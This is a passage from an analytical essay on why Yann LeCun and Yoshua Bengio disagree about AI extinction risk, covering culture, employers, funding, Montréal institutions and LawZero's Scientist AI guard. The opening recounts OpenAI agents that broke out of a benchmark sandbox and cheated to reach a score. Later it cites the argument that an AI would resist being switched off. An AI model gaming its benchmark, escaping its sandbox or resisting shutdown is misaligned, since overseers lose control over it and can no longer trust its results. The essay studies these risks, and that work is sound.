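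Bengio suggested that the cause lies in how companies train the models. Agents that have learned to pursue a score will look for the most effective way to get it, which may be cheating. Agents with overlapping goals also have a reason to cooperate. In his September essay, he called these explanations hypotheses. He accepted that cybersecurity matters but thought it was only part of the problem. A better sandbox does not change the training, and a more capable agent will be better at escaping.

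Bengio told the Security Council that the agents had acted "against instructions". His account can be reconciled with LeCun's, although the two seem to contradict each other. The agents pursued the goal OpenAI had set, a good result on the benchmark, by means OpenAI had not intended. LeCun emphasises the goal and Bengio the means. To Bengio, a machine that does what it was asked in a way nobody wanted is a small example of the danger.

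LeCun and Bengio make different predictions. If LeCun is right, break-ins should become rare once companies build competent sandboxes. Bengio expects the behaviour to become more severe as models improve, unless developers change how they train them. A few more years of incident reports could show who is right, without any reference to where the two men were educated.

Others outside France shared LeCun's reading. More than two months before his interview, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey in England, said of the agent, "It was asked to do something, and it did it" (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *What OpenAI’s rogue agent really did in the Hugging Face hack*). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also held OpenAI's management responsible.

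### The best case for culture

The best evidence for a French influence comes from VivaTech, where LeCun compared the safety lobby to the Church resisting the printing press. He said that printing brought mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism, and that anyone who would block language models as too dangerous is "being a medieval obscurantist".

This is the language of French secularism. French anticlericals often accused the Church of "obscurantism", meaning that it kept people ignorant in order to rule them. French state schools have long taught the Enlightenment as a national achievement, and LeCun had all his schooling in France. Someone with that education might easily see a dispute about access to AI as another contest between those who spread knowledge and those who hoard it. LeCun's warning that without a variety of AI assistants "culture is in big trouble" also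 recalls France's long campaign to protect its films and music from American competition.

But the argument does not depend on the Church. In March 2023 the American economist Tyler Cowen also compared AI to the printing press, whose effects nobody could have predicted, and concluded that people should go ahead with AI. Appeals to the Enlightenment are not uniquely French either. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who grew up in English-speaking Montréal, dismissed fears of an AI takeover in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). LeCun was also speaking to a French audience in Paris. In his interview with Forlini in a New York café, he instead criticised bad sandboxes and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes extinction risks seriously.

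It is also too easy to find French precedents for an argument after hearing it. Bengio's argument, for example, has at least two. France wrote the precautionary principle into its constitution in 2005, for environmental damage, and the most famous argument for acting on an uncertain but enormous stake is the wager of Blaise Pascal, a Frenchman. However French an argument sounds, hearing it from LeCun should raise the odds of the cultural claim only if French sceptics use it more often than other sceptics do.

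### The same arguments from people with no French background

Every step of LeCun's case has supporters who were not raised in France. In 2015, four years before LeCun's essay with Zador, Pinker argued that people who fear a machine takeover are projecting the psychology of dominant males onto intelligence. That same year Andrew Ng, who was born in London, grew up in Hong Kong and Singapore and made his career in American AI, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 Ng said some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open source.

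The investor Marc Andreessen, another American, made a similar argument about power that June, using an old story about "Baptists and bootleggers". Preachers campaigned for bans on alcohol out of conviction, and smugglers welcomed the bans because they made money from them. So the suspicion that someone profits from alarm about AI has an American source.

Mitchell is a less exact match. She reaches LeCun's conclusion, but she thinks human-level AI is much further away and does not share his confidence in his own research. Her case still counts against the schooling explanation, which treats the demand for proof as a French habit. Byrnes thought that Mitchell, who is American, seemed to demand a mathematical model, already tested against data, before she would take the risk seriously. By contrast, he attributed LeCun's optimism mainly to LeCun's belief that he roughly knows how to build an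 obedient machine.

Bengio's arguments are no more Canadian or French than LeCun's. Geoffrey Hinton, who was born in London and worked for decades in Toronto, makes almost exactly the same argument about instrumental goals as Bengio. He warned in September 2026 that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (Ma, 2026, in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). The following month he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator, according to Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

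Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley, had given a simple version of the self-preservation argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it could not then fetch the coffee. Bengio's FAQ cites both Russell's book and Hinton's talks, so he did not reach all of this independently. Sceptics share arguments too. Ng and LeCun appeared together in April 2023 to oppose a pause in AI development, and Ng wrote his doctorate under Michael I. Jordan. Arguments about AI risk seem to spread among colleagues and readers, most of whom work in English, largely regardless of nationality.

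By October 2026 the most prominent sceptics in the American press included Jensen Huang, the Taiwanese-born head of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) described him as the leading opponent of "AI doomerism". Jordan, an American sceptic, reversed the national stereotype by likening alarm about AI to French intellectual life. He told Cerf that young employees of AI companies get together to discuss grand science-fiction ideas "a bit like in Parisian cafés in the 1920s".

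Doubts about language models do not make people sceptical about AI risk either. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist who has criticised these models for years, still found the Hugging Face hack disconcerting. Byrnes accepts one of LeCun's main premises, that language models are a dead end, but he is nearer to Bengio on the risk and puts the chance of human extinction from AI within fifty years above 10%.

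### Which arguments persuade people

Culture could still influence how people respond to arguments. Two researchers could understand Bengio's FAQ equally well, yet the one who went to school in France might give the frightening possibilities less weight. Neither would mention school when explaining why, but the reasons people give are an unreliable guide to what moved them. Bengio had read about AI safety for years before he acted on it, and he now blames the delay on "motivated reasoning", a wish to go on believing that his work was harmless.

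An experiment could look for this kind of influence. Researchers raised in France and in the United States would each read one of two versions of the same case for concern, chosen at random. One version would talk about superintelligence and the fate of humanity, and the other would describe the same events as an engineering failure. Everybody would estimate the risk before and after reading. If secularism makes French people hear prophecy in talk of superintelligence, the engineering version should raise the French readers' estimates more than the superintelligence version does, and this difference should be smaller or absent among the Americans. An equal difference in both groups would count against the secularism explanation, even if the French were more sceptical than the Americans both before and after reading.

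## Do employers and funding explain why they parted?

LeCun's twelve years at Meta are the obvious alternative to his French schooling as an explanation for his scepticism. A company that builds AI would presumably rather its chief scientist did not think AI might kill everyone. But employers and beliefs could be linked in several ways, which make different predictions about people who change jobs:

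- Pay: people come to believe what suits whoever pays them. Their views should shift after a change of employer.
- Choice: people take jobs with employers who suit the beliefs they already hold. The belief should come before the job.
- Investment: people who have given decades to a line of research resist the idea that it is dangerous, whoever pays for it. Their views should follow the research from one employer to the next.

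We can test these against the order in which things happened. (Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021.)

| Date | LeCun | Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Professor at New York University (NYU); in December becomes head of Facebook's new AI laboratory | Professor at the Université de Montréal |
| 2014 | Says existential risk is very distant but a serious problem | |
| January 2015 | Signs an open letter on making AI robust and beneficial | Signs the same letter |
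| 2016 | Says people would have to be "very stupid" to let AI become an existential threat | Says some people grossly overestimate progress; co-founds Element AI |
| 2017–19 | Says human-level AI is decades away; co-writes "Don't Fear the Terminator" | Reads Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* but still thinks the danger remote |
| March 2023 | Chief AI scientist at Meta, still a sceptic | Same university and institute; signs the letter calling for a pause |
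| 2025 | Leaves Meta late in the year to start AMI Labs | Launches LawZero in June |
| October 2026 | Says he is not worried "at all" about extinction | Asks safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies |

### LeCun before and during Facebook

The best evidence of LeCun's outlook before Facebook hired him is a Google+ post from earlier in 2013, which Marcus quoted in *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* (2014). LeCun complained that AI had "died" about four times in five decades because people made wild claims, often to impress investors or funding agencies, and could not deliver. The passages Marcus quoted do not mention extinction.

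LeCun dismissed the idea of robot overlords almost as soon as he got the job. A week after the announcement, he told The Daily Beast that the neural networks of the day were "incredibly small" compared with any animal's brain. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, he said that machines as intelligent as humans were "far away, there's no question of this". In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014), he said that machines would eventually rival people, but that progress that looks exponential may be the start of an S-shaped curve that later flattens. He added that futurists "have an incentive to make bold predictions".

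So LeCun doubted AI hype before Facebook paid him. His scepticism about extinction may not predate his salary, but a week of employment is unlikely to have changed his mind. The way he bargained does not fit the idea that he adjusted his opinions in advance to please a future employer. By his own account, he told Facebook that he was happy at NYU, suggested other people, and joined only once Mark Zuckerberg accepted that he would stay in New York and keep his professorship part-time.

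LeCun's early statements were milder than his later ones. In a 2014 Reddit question session, he said that machines were "very, very far" from being intelligent enough to present an existential risk, but that people should take the problem very seriously. In January 2015 he signed an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on extreme risks. The letter called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). In 2016 he still said of an existential threat, "I’m not saying that it’s impossible" (City A.M., *Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*). By the time TIME profiled him as Meta's chief AI scientist, he was calling such fears "preposterous" and comparing them to an "apocalyptic cult".

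This hardening is the best evidence that Meta influenced him. Digital Trends reported that he rejected the idea of an AI takeover in a BBC interview at a Meta event in Paris in June 2023. But the political situation had also changed since 2014, when hardly any government was thinking of restricting AI because of extinction risk. By 2023, restrictions on publishing powerful models had become a real possibility. LeCun had long believed in open research, and Meta was publishing its models openly. His convictions and his employer's interests both gave him a reason to speak more forcefully, so the change in tone cannot show which one caused it.

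His reasons are a little suspicious, too. In April 2017 he said that human-level AI was still decades away (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). By the Munk Debate of 2023 he thought it might arrive in 5 to 20 years. If he had been calm mainly because it was far off, the shorter estimate should have worried him. It apparently did not, as we would expect if he had settled on his conclusion first. In his defence, he had already given a separate reason in 2016, that people would have to be very stupid to let AI threaten their existence, so he did not invent this argument once human-level AI began to look closer.

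LeCun also disagreed with Meta about large language models, which mattered far more to its business. Meta was spending heavily on them, but while he worked there he said publicly that they would not lead to artificial general intelligence, as TechSpot reported. If his pay shaped his beliefs, it should have shaped his view of these models.

### Leaving Meta

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun gave research reasons for leaving: he wanted to build "world models" and thought language models were a dead end. A world model is a system that learns how its surroundings behave so that it can predict what an action will do. By March 2026 he had raised about $1 billion to develop world models at AMI Labs.

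The pay explanation predicts that LeCun's scepticism should have softened once Meta stopped paying him, but the comments Forlini reported in October 2026 don't sound like those of someone whose employer had been making him hide his fears. He was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Her headline applies the phrase "zero concerns" to human extinction, but he used it about the recent incidents with rogue agents. He also said that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism.

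But AMI Labs gives LeCun a new stake, probably a more personal one than a salary. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is developing world models for industry. It needs customers who are not frightened of AI, and the licensing that Bengio wants could delay its products. LeCun told Forlini that warnings of extinction are bad for the AI industry, and called them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Eleven days later, at a meeting about industrial AI in Seoul, he called an AI takeover science fiction. According to iNews24, he also said that robots need a completely new kind of AI system, which AMI Labs is trying to develop.

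LeCun remained sceptical after leaving Meta, so his scepticism did not depend on Meta in particular. It might still depend on having a commercial interest in AI, which he has had since December 2013 with at most a short gap. If he ever sells his share of AMI Labs and goes back to being only a professor, his opinions then will be much better evidence of whether it does.

### How Bengio changed his mind

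Bengio used to be calm about AI risk for much the same reason as LeCun. *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Bengio, 2016), an interview, carried the subheading that people who worry about dangerously intelligent machines are "misunderstanding the state of computer science". An editor probably wrote that line, but Bengio himself said that some people were "grossly overestimating the progress that has been made", in a passage that V_V posted on LessWrong. In the discussion that followed, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, one reader said that he and LeCun both thought advanced AI was far from imminent and approved of other people thinking about its long-term safety.

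Bengio read Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019 and understood the argument that a superhuman AI might escape human control, but it had little effect on him. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls still thinking that human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that research was on a good path overall.

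When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured, because it had mastered language better than he had expected. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and he saw progress in deliberate reasoning. He had thought this would need new ideas, but OpenAI seemed to have achieved it mostly with more computing power and training. He had also spent over two years on a method of his own that might close the remaining gap in reasoning. If the gap was smaller than he had thought, and he might be about to help close it, human-level AI could be near. He cut his estimate of how long it would take to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

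That March he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. In May he described the companies' race as "a vicious circle", according to Fortune (2023). He had already told Knight (2018), in *One of the fathers of AI is worried about its future*, that he disliked the idea of an AI race between countries.

Nothing in Bengio's finances changed in early 2023 that would explain why he became alarmed then. He held the same university post before and after he changed his mind. TIME wrote that industry salaries had never tempted him, which slightly overstates it, since he had co-founded a start-up, Element AI. But he sold no safety research through the company, and another company bought it in 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

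### Bengio's explanation

Bengio thinks the main obstacle was psychological. He had told the BBC that the subject is emotionally hard for people who have built a career and an identity around doing something useful. A BBC headline in May 2023 described him as feeling "lost" over his life's work, which he says he never said. Researchers want to see themselves as good people with a worthwhile purpose, so they look for reassuring arguments when someone suggests that their work could be catastrophic. He also mentions that he could not stop thinking about his grandchild, who was then 20 months old.

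This is a believable account of his own delay. He knew the argument in 2019 but did not act on it, and his work was the same when he later did. His grandchild may have made the danger vivid, but the child was about a year old when ChatGPT appeared, so the birth alone does not explain the timing.

Psychological bias is a much weaker explanation of why other researchers disagree. Anyone can call an opponent's calm "resistance", and the opponent has no way to prove otherwise. Warning humanity of a danger can also give a person a flattering self-image. Bengio partly admits this when he says that biases probably still affect his own thinking and asks people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

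His essay also includes an example in which employers and careers seem to matter little. In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi discussed whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Both were European immigrants working at Columbia University in New York, and both were experts looking at the same evidence. They disagreed about what caution requires, much as LeCun and Bengio do now.

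Bengio's account of how he changed his mind has become more dramatic. In 2023 he wrote that he first looked for ChatGPT's mistakes, and that his concern then "gradually grew" over the winter and spring. In his open letter of October 2026, he says that when ChatGPT came out "the cognitive dissonance became too much" and that "at that moment" he felt he had no choice. The earlier account is probably more accurate, since he wrote it within months of the events. It also better fits the explanation that evidence changed his mind, because his worry grew as he learned what the systems could do.

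### Nine years in different jobs

When Facebook first wanted advice about deep learning in 2013, it called both LeCun and Bengio. LeCun went to work there and Bengio remained a full-time professor. Because they were close colleagues with similar opinions at the time, we can compare what happened to their opinions afterwards.

LeCun joined Facebook in December 2013, but for more than nine years afterwards hardly any gap is visible between his views on AI risk and Bengio's. They signed the same letter in 2015, and in 2016 readers who followed the subject closely saw them as allies. The gap opened in early 2023, when neither changed jobs but both saw ChatGPT and GPT-4. This is strong evidence, at least for these two men, against the simple explanation that a Facebook salary turned scientists into sceptics. Bengio was calm about existential risk for years without a salary from an AI company,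 so LeCun's calm in those years can be explained without one.

A subtler version of this explanation is still possible. A salary may have little effect while a danger seems remote, but make people slower to respond once there is evidence for it. Bengio could take ChatGPT as a warning and keep his post, while LeCun, as Meta's chief AI scientist, would have had to explain to his employer why it should stop doing what it had hired him to do. Both this version and the claim that LeCun had a better reason than Bengio for staying calm predict exactly the pattern in the table. To choose between them, we need to know how other people who worked for large AI companies when ChatGPT came out responded to it.

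### Hinton and the freedom to speak

Geoffrey Hinton is the natural comparison because he shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio. He had worked for Google since 2013 and became worried about AI while still there. In March 2023, CBS asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, and he replied, "That’s not inconceivable." He resigned that May so that he could speak more freely.

Hinton became concerned about AI risk while working at Google. According to TIME, Bengio says the two of them reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other", he at a university and Hinton at one of the world's biggest AI companies. We can add Hinton to the earlier illustrative calculation, in which working for a big AI company raised the chance of scepticism from 0.5 to 0.8. LeCun and Bengio together multiplied the odds of the institutional claim by 1.6. Hinton's concern multiplies them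 by 0.4, bringing the total to 0.64. His case does not affect the cultural claim, because he did not grow up in France. Adding him turns slight support for the institutional claim into slight evidence against it, which mostly shows that three cases cannot settle much.

Hinton was 75, had enough money to retire, and was famous enough to be heard anywhere. A younger engineer with a mortgage might find it harder to reach the same conclusion about AI risk, or to admit it.

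Hinton's resignation shows that an employer can restrain what scientists say without changing what they believe. Considering how his warnings would affect Google was enough to restrain him, without any need for a threat. Company scientists may therefore sound less worried in public than they are, and a count of sceptics based on interviews will be too high. LeCun does not seem to have been restrained in this way, since he expressed the same views after leaving Meta, in ruder terms.

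Some employees of leading AI companies stay despite being alarmed about AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that people at those companies "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In a passage that Bengio's open letter quotes, he describes "almost resignation" among colleagues who try to make their own part of the work as safe as they can. The heads of both companies also publicly warn of catastrophe. Working at a leading AI company does not guarantee scepticism, so anyone who attributes LeCun's views to his employer has to explain how Meta differed.

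### Does alarm attract money?

Sceptics make the opposite accusation, that researchers sound alarmed because it helps them get grants. In Bengio's case the accusation has some basis. LawZero's backers include the Gates Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving, according to *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026). Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is a large American funder with roots in effective altruism, the movement that LeCun accuses of having an agenda. In autumn 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, and Bengio wrote that he had a plan to secure billions more.

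If the accusation is meant to explain why he changed his mind, the dates do not fit. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, launched LawZero 27 months later, and received the government commitments more than a year after that. Even if he foresaw the money, he did not need to become alarmed to get it. Open Philanthropy had given Mila $2.4 million in 2017 for research on the risks of advanced AI, part of it for Bengio's own group, and he stayed calm for another five years. If grants from worried philanthropists could make him worried, he should have become worried around then.

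Money could still influence what Bengio says now. In January 2026 he told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his research pointed to a technical solution. That message is convenient for a fundraiser, since donors are most likely to give when a danger is serious and the applicant has a remedy. Bengio has not become complacent. Ten months later, CBS News quoted him in the title of *"We're racing towards huge dangers"* (2026). But outsiders should check his confidence in LawZero's design as carefully as LeCun's confidence in his own design.

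A student choosing a research topic today has a financial incentive that Bengio did not have in 2023. A large fund for AI safety creates jobs, and people who take them acquire a reason to think that the danger is serious. Companies spend much larger sums on building AI, and the jobs this creates give people a reason to doubt the danger. LeCun and Bengio each point to the influence of money on the other side. In 2024 Bengio said that technology lobbies were influencing governments, researchers and investors "to try to push the ecosystem towards rejecting any kind of governance intervention", according to Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*.

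### Choosing an employer to suit a belief

The dates fit the choice explanation much better than the pay explanation, because in each case the belief came before the move. Hinton became worried and then left Google. Bengio became worried and then founded a laboratory devoted to the problem. LeCun concluded that language models were a dead end and then left a company committed to them.

LeCun's decision to join Facebook in 2013 is less clear. In his account of the negotiations, he mentions his research ambitions, his professorship and New York, but not AI risk. Few AI scientists thought much about it then, so he is unlikely to have chosen Facebook because it shared his view of extinction risk. He might have chosen it because he was optimistic about technology in general, and that optimism would later have made him a sceptic wherever he worked.

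In his open letter of 8 October 2026, Bengio asks researchers to make this kind of choice deliberately. He addresses those he trained and those who trained on his work, and tells the ones who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all better access to information and resources than the public has. But he argues that the companies' safety work conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model, and that competition and shareholders constrain even chief executives who share his fears. The letter is also partly a recruitment advertisement for organisations such as LawZero, which he says lack "people like you".

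If many people follow his advice, the leading companies will lose their most worried employees. The remaining staff will be more sceptical on average, even though no company has changed anyone's mind. A later survey might then find a strong link between working for an AI company and scepticism, which a careless reader would take as proof that pay shapes belief. Emigration could have the same effect in France if its worried researchers leave for London or Montréal.

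### Decades in one line of research

The investment explanation also survives, and unlike the other two, it explains why LeCun's opinion changed so little when his job did. His research programme moved with him. In their conversation *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss work that Manyika traces from the image-recognition networks of LeCun's early career to newer kinds of machine learning. At Bell Labs, NYU and Meta, LeCun was trying to build machines that learn about the world, and he is still trying at AMI Labs. Because his investment in this research has been constant, however, we cannot compare his opinion with and without it.

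Bengio provides only part of that comparison. He had worked on neural networks since 1986, so by 2023 he had about as much to lose as LeCun from deciding that the work was dangerous. He says this delayed his change of mind for years, but it did not prevent it. A long career in the field can therefore at most slow such a change, and something else has to explain why Bengio overcame his reluctance and LeCun did not. LeCun would say that he had nothing to overcome, because the evidence does not show a danger.

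Both men now have a new investment to protect. Each is developing a type of AI that he expects to be safe by design, and each thinks the industry's leading systems are on the wrong path. If the investment explanation is right, each will judge his own design more gently than other people's. The first time a system from AMI Labs or LawZero does something alarming will be a good test. LeCun might blame a flaw in the sandbox, and Bengio a detail of the training, when each would have blamed the basic design of a rival's system. If so, their years of work have probably influenced them more than either admits.

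## How did Montréal become a centre of AI safety work?

Bengio had run a laboratory in Montréal for thirty years before he became alarmed about AI. By 2023 the city also had a large research institute and a well-known code of AI ethics. The dates and documents suggest that neither gave rise to the city's concern about extinction, although the institute made it much easier for Bengio to act once he was worried.

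### An institute for economic growth

Bengio started his laboratory at the Université de Montréal in 1993. In 2017 his university and McGill turned it into the present Mila, a joint institute. That May the Québec government promised C$100 million over five years for a "cluster" of AI research and business, according to CNW Telbec's *100 millions de dollars pour la création de la grappe québécoise* (2017). A year later, Mila (2018) announced that it would receive up to C$80 million from the province over five years. CIFAR added C$44 million under the federal government's AI strategy. When Mila moved into a converted building in the Mile-Ex district in January 2019, it had 35 professors and more than 375 members, and a dozen corporate laboratories shared the space.

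The province funded AI to promote economic growth. At the opening, the economy minister, Pierre Fitzgibbon, said that Québec had to keep its lead in AI and commercialise the results "to create more wealth" (Mila, 2019). In 2022 a new provincial plan set aside C$217 million for AI, mostly for university research, training, start-ups and adoption by business (Mila, 2022).

Bengio's warnings did not change these reasons much. In February 2026 the province gave Mila another C$36 million. Jean Boulet, then economy minister, spoke of wealth, global competitiveness and "ethical and responsible" AI. None of the politicians quoted in Mila (2026) mentioned extinction or loss of control.

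### What the Montréal Declaration covered

Québec's reputation for AI ethics owes a lot to the Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The university began consulting on it in November 2017 and held 15 workshops over three months. The university says more than 500 citizens, experts and other interested people took part. About 500 people attended the signing on 4 December 2018, according to Robohub's *The Montréal Declaration*.

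The Declaration has ten principles: well-being, autonomy, privacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity, caution, responsibility and sustainable development. It does not mention extinction, superintelligence or an AI escaping human control. The risks in its preamble are lost jobs, lower living standards, political manipulation, inequality, violations of rights and damage to the environment. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher who helped write it, raised similar worries when he presented it to Canada's Parliament. In the transcript on openparliament.ca, he talks about automated administrative decisions, default options that steer people's choices, and personalised recommendations.

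Three passages come closer to existential risk:

- Under responsibility, only human beings may take the decision to kill. This concerns autonomous weapons.
- Under democratic participation, people must always be able to verify that AI systems are doing what their makers programmed them to do. Someone worried about loss of control would want this too, but the surrounding clauses are about explaining decisions to the people they affect.
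- Under caution, it is prudent to restrict access to an algorithm if misuse would endanger public health or safety and has "a high probability of occurrence".

The caution clause is about people misusing AI, and its requirement of a high probability would exclude most arguments about extinction. Bengio's later case depends on taking an uncertain danger seriously because the harm would be so large. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, but 1% would not count as a high probability.

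The omission was avoidable in 2018. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California, where participants agreed on 23 principles for AI. One was that efforts to reduce catastrophic and existential risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact". The 1% danger would easily warrant such efforts by that standard. Bengio signed those principles too.

He was also one of the Declaration's 18 authors, as was Joëlle Pineau, a McGill professor who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory in Montréal. Four months before the consultation began, both had received money to study the risks of advanced AI, so they knew about the subject. But only four of the 18 were professors of computer science, and most of the others worked in law, ethics, philosophy or the social sciences. Bengio still thought the danger was remote. Citizens in a workshop were probably more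 interested in whether an algorithm could refuse them a loan than in the risks of advanced AI.

Concern about extinction therefore did not grow out of the Declaration. The Declaration says that it reflects the moral and political culture of the society that produced it, so if Québec had a special sensitivity to existential risk, we would expect to find it there. But omitting the risk did not amount to dismissing it, and the text was meant to be revised as knowledge advanced.

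Québec's ethics tradition also supplied some of the people for later safety work, though not the original alarm about AI risk. Catherine Régis, a law professor and another of the authors, later co-directed the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body. In 2025 she was worried that governments were turning from safety to adoption, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*.

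### A small safety group before 2023

A few people at Mila were studying the dangers of advanced AI well before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, split its 2017 grant between the city's two main universities, with US$1.6 million going to Bengio and his colleagues and US$800,000 to Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

A forum thread from the time, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, contains some gossip about how this came about. One commenter recalled that Bengio had been "pretty dismissive" of the issue three years earlier, and credited the Asilomar conference with changing his mind. Another wrote that David Krueger, one of Bengio's graduate students, ran AI safety meetups at Mila and had played a significant part in getting Bengio interested. If they were right, a student and an American non-profit persuaded Bengio that the problem deserved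 research, though not that it was urgent.

Open Philanthropy later paid about US$238,000 for a project on AI consciousness, which Mila carried out with the Future of Humanity Institute, then at Oxford. Open Philanthropy's *Mila AI Safety Research* records a further US$2 million over two years. These sums were small by Mila's standards. The 2017 grant was worth about C$3 million, while Québec and CIFAR together had promised C$124 million, roughly forty times as much.

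By 2017, Montréal had a little research on existential risk, which had begun before the Declaration and independently of it. The research drew its funding and several of its main ideas from English-speaking countries.

### From persuasion to a laboratory

After ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind in early 2023, Bengio first tried to persuade people. That November the British government chose him to chair what became the International AI Safety Report, to which about 100 experts contributed. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The job made him a scientific adviser to many governments, but it did not create a laboratory in Montréal.

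He began working on one in spring 2024, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Mila incubated LawZero, which opened in June 2025. Its name, LoiZéro in French, refers to Isaac Asimov's "zeroth law", which forbids a robot to harm humanity. Its early donors included the Future of Life Institute, Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences (the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy) and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on extinction risks.

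LawZero grew quickly. The opening figures below come from The Logic's *Ex-BrainBox AI boss to lead Bengio’s non-profit lab*. LawZero (2025) announced the Gates Foundation's grant.

| Date | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More than 15 researchers | US$30 million from donors |
| August 2025 | | Gates grant brings the total to over US$35 million |
| February 2026 | About 30 | Letter of intent from the Canadian government |
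| July 2026 | About 40 | |
| September 2026 | | Up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany |
| Planned | 100 by mid-2027, later well over 300 | |

The Canadian and German money is worth up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). The full amount would be more than eight times what Québec had given Mila that February. LawZero will spend the money on researchers, an office in Berlin, and computing power from two Canadian companies.

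The governments paying for this work may not share Bengio's estimate of the danger. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, welcomed the grant as a way of strengthening "Canada's sovereign AI capacity". Seven months earlier, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) had listed safe-by-design AI, LawZero's specialty, as a possible area for cooperation. That alliance's main aim was to make both countries less dependent on foreign technology. An official who thinks extinction very unlikely could still support LawZero as a promising Canadian laboratory.

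The federal government also provides some smaller funding. In June 2025 the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute gave ten projects C$100,000 each for a year (Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*), and Bengio leads one of them. The next month Canada joined a British fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. The Government of Canada (2025) named Bengio among the fund's advisers.

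Mila's own safety work is mostly about harms other than extinction. In October 2025 it launched an AI Safety Studio and announced that the first project would build filters to stop chatbots from helping distressed young people to kill themselves (Mila, 2025). In 2026 it partnered with ROOST, which develops open-source safety tools, to work on young people's safety. The six strategic priorities on Mila's website in December 2026 were health, responsible AI, environment and energy, science, language and image, and robotics. People who call Montréal a centre of AI safety may be counting work on suicide prevention together with work on extinction. Both are worthwhile, but an institute can work on suicide prevention without accepting any of Bengio's arguments about extinction.

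### Scientist AI

LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a system that would predict and explain without having goals of its own. Leading AI companies, by contrast, sell agents that pursue whatever goal a user sets. Bengio thinks a very capable system is dangerous because of its goals, so he wants to build one without them. Scientist AI's French name is "IA-chercheuse", or researcher AI (Fortin, 2026, *ALL IN 2026*).

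LawZero's design has three main parts:

1. Developers mark the difference between a fact and somebody's claim. An ordinary language model that reads "the earth is flat" learns that people write such sentences. Scientist AI should learn that somebody wrote the sentence and, separately, that it is false.
2. Developers train the system without rewarding it for what happens after it gives an answer. A weather forecaster who earns a commission on umbrellas has a reason to predict rain, but one who is paid only for accuracy does not.
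3. One component suggests possible explanations, and a neutral component estimates how probable each one is.

LawZero's immediate aim is to use Scientist AI as a guard for other companies' agents. If an agent proposed to delete a company's security records, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that this would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the probability were above a set limit.

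Such a guard would have to be very accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents propose a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. If the guard catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones, it blocks 99 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones. A company whose customers complain about the delays might raise the limit, which would let more harmful actions through.

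A system without goals can also become part of one that has them. Somebody could repeatedly ask Scientist AI which action is most likely to achieve an aim, and carry out each answer. The combination would behave like an agent. Scientist AI could be dangerous if misused, even if its answers were honest, so LawZero would have to control who uses it and how.

In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* presented a mathematical framework for the argument that the design is safe. This is more than most laboratories offer, but engineers would still have to show that a real trained network satisfies the assumptions the proof depends on. LawZero also does not yet know what it will sell. Its executives told Patriquin that they might attach the guard to existing models, build the method into other companies' systems, or eventually offer a complete alternative to ChatGPT.

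### Founder, money, students and donors

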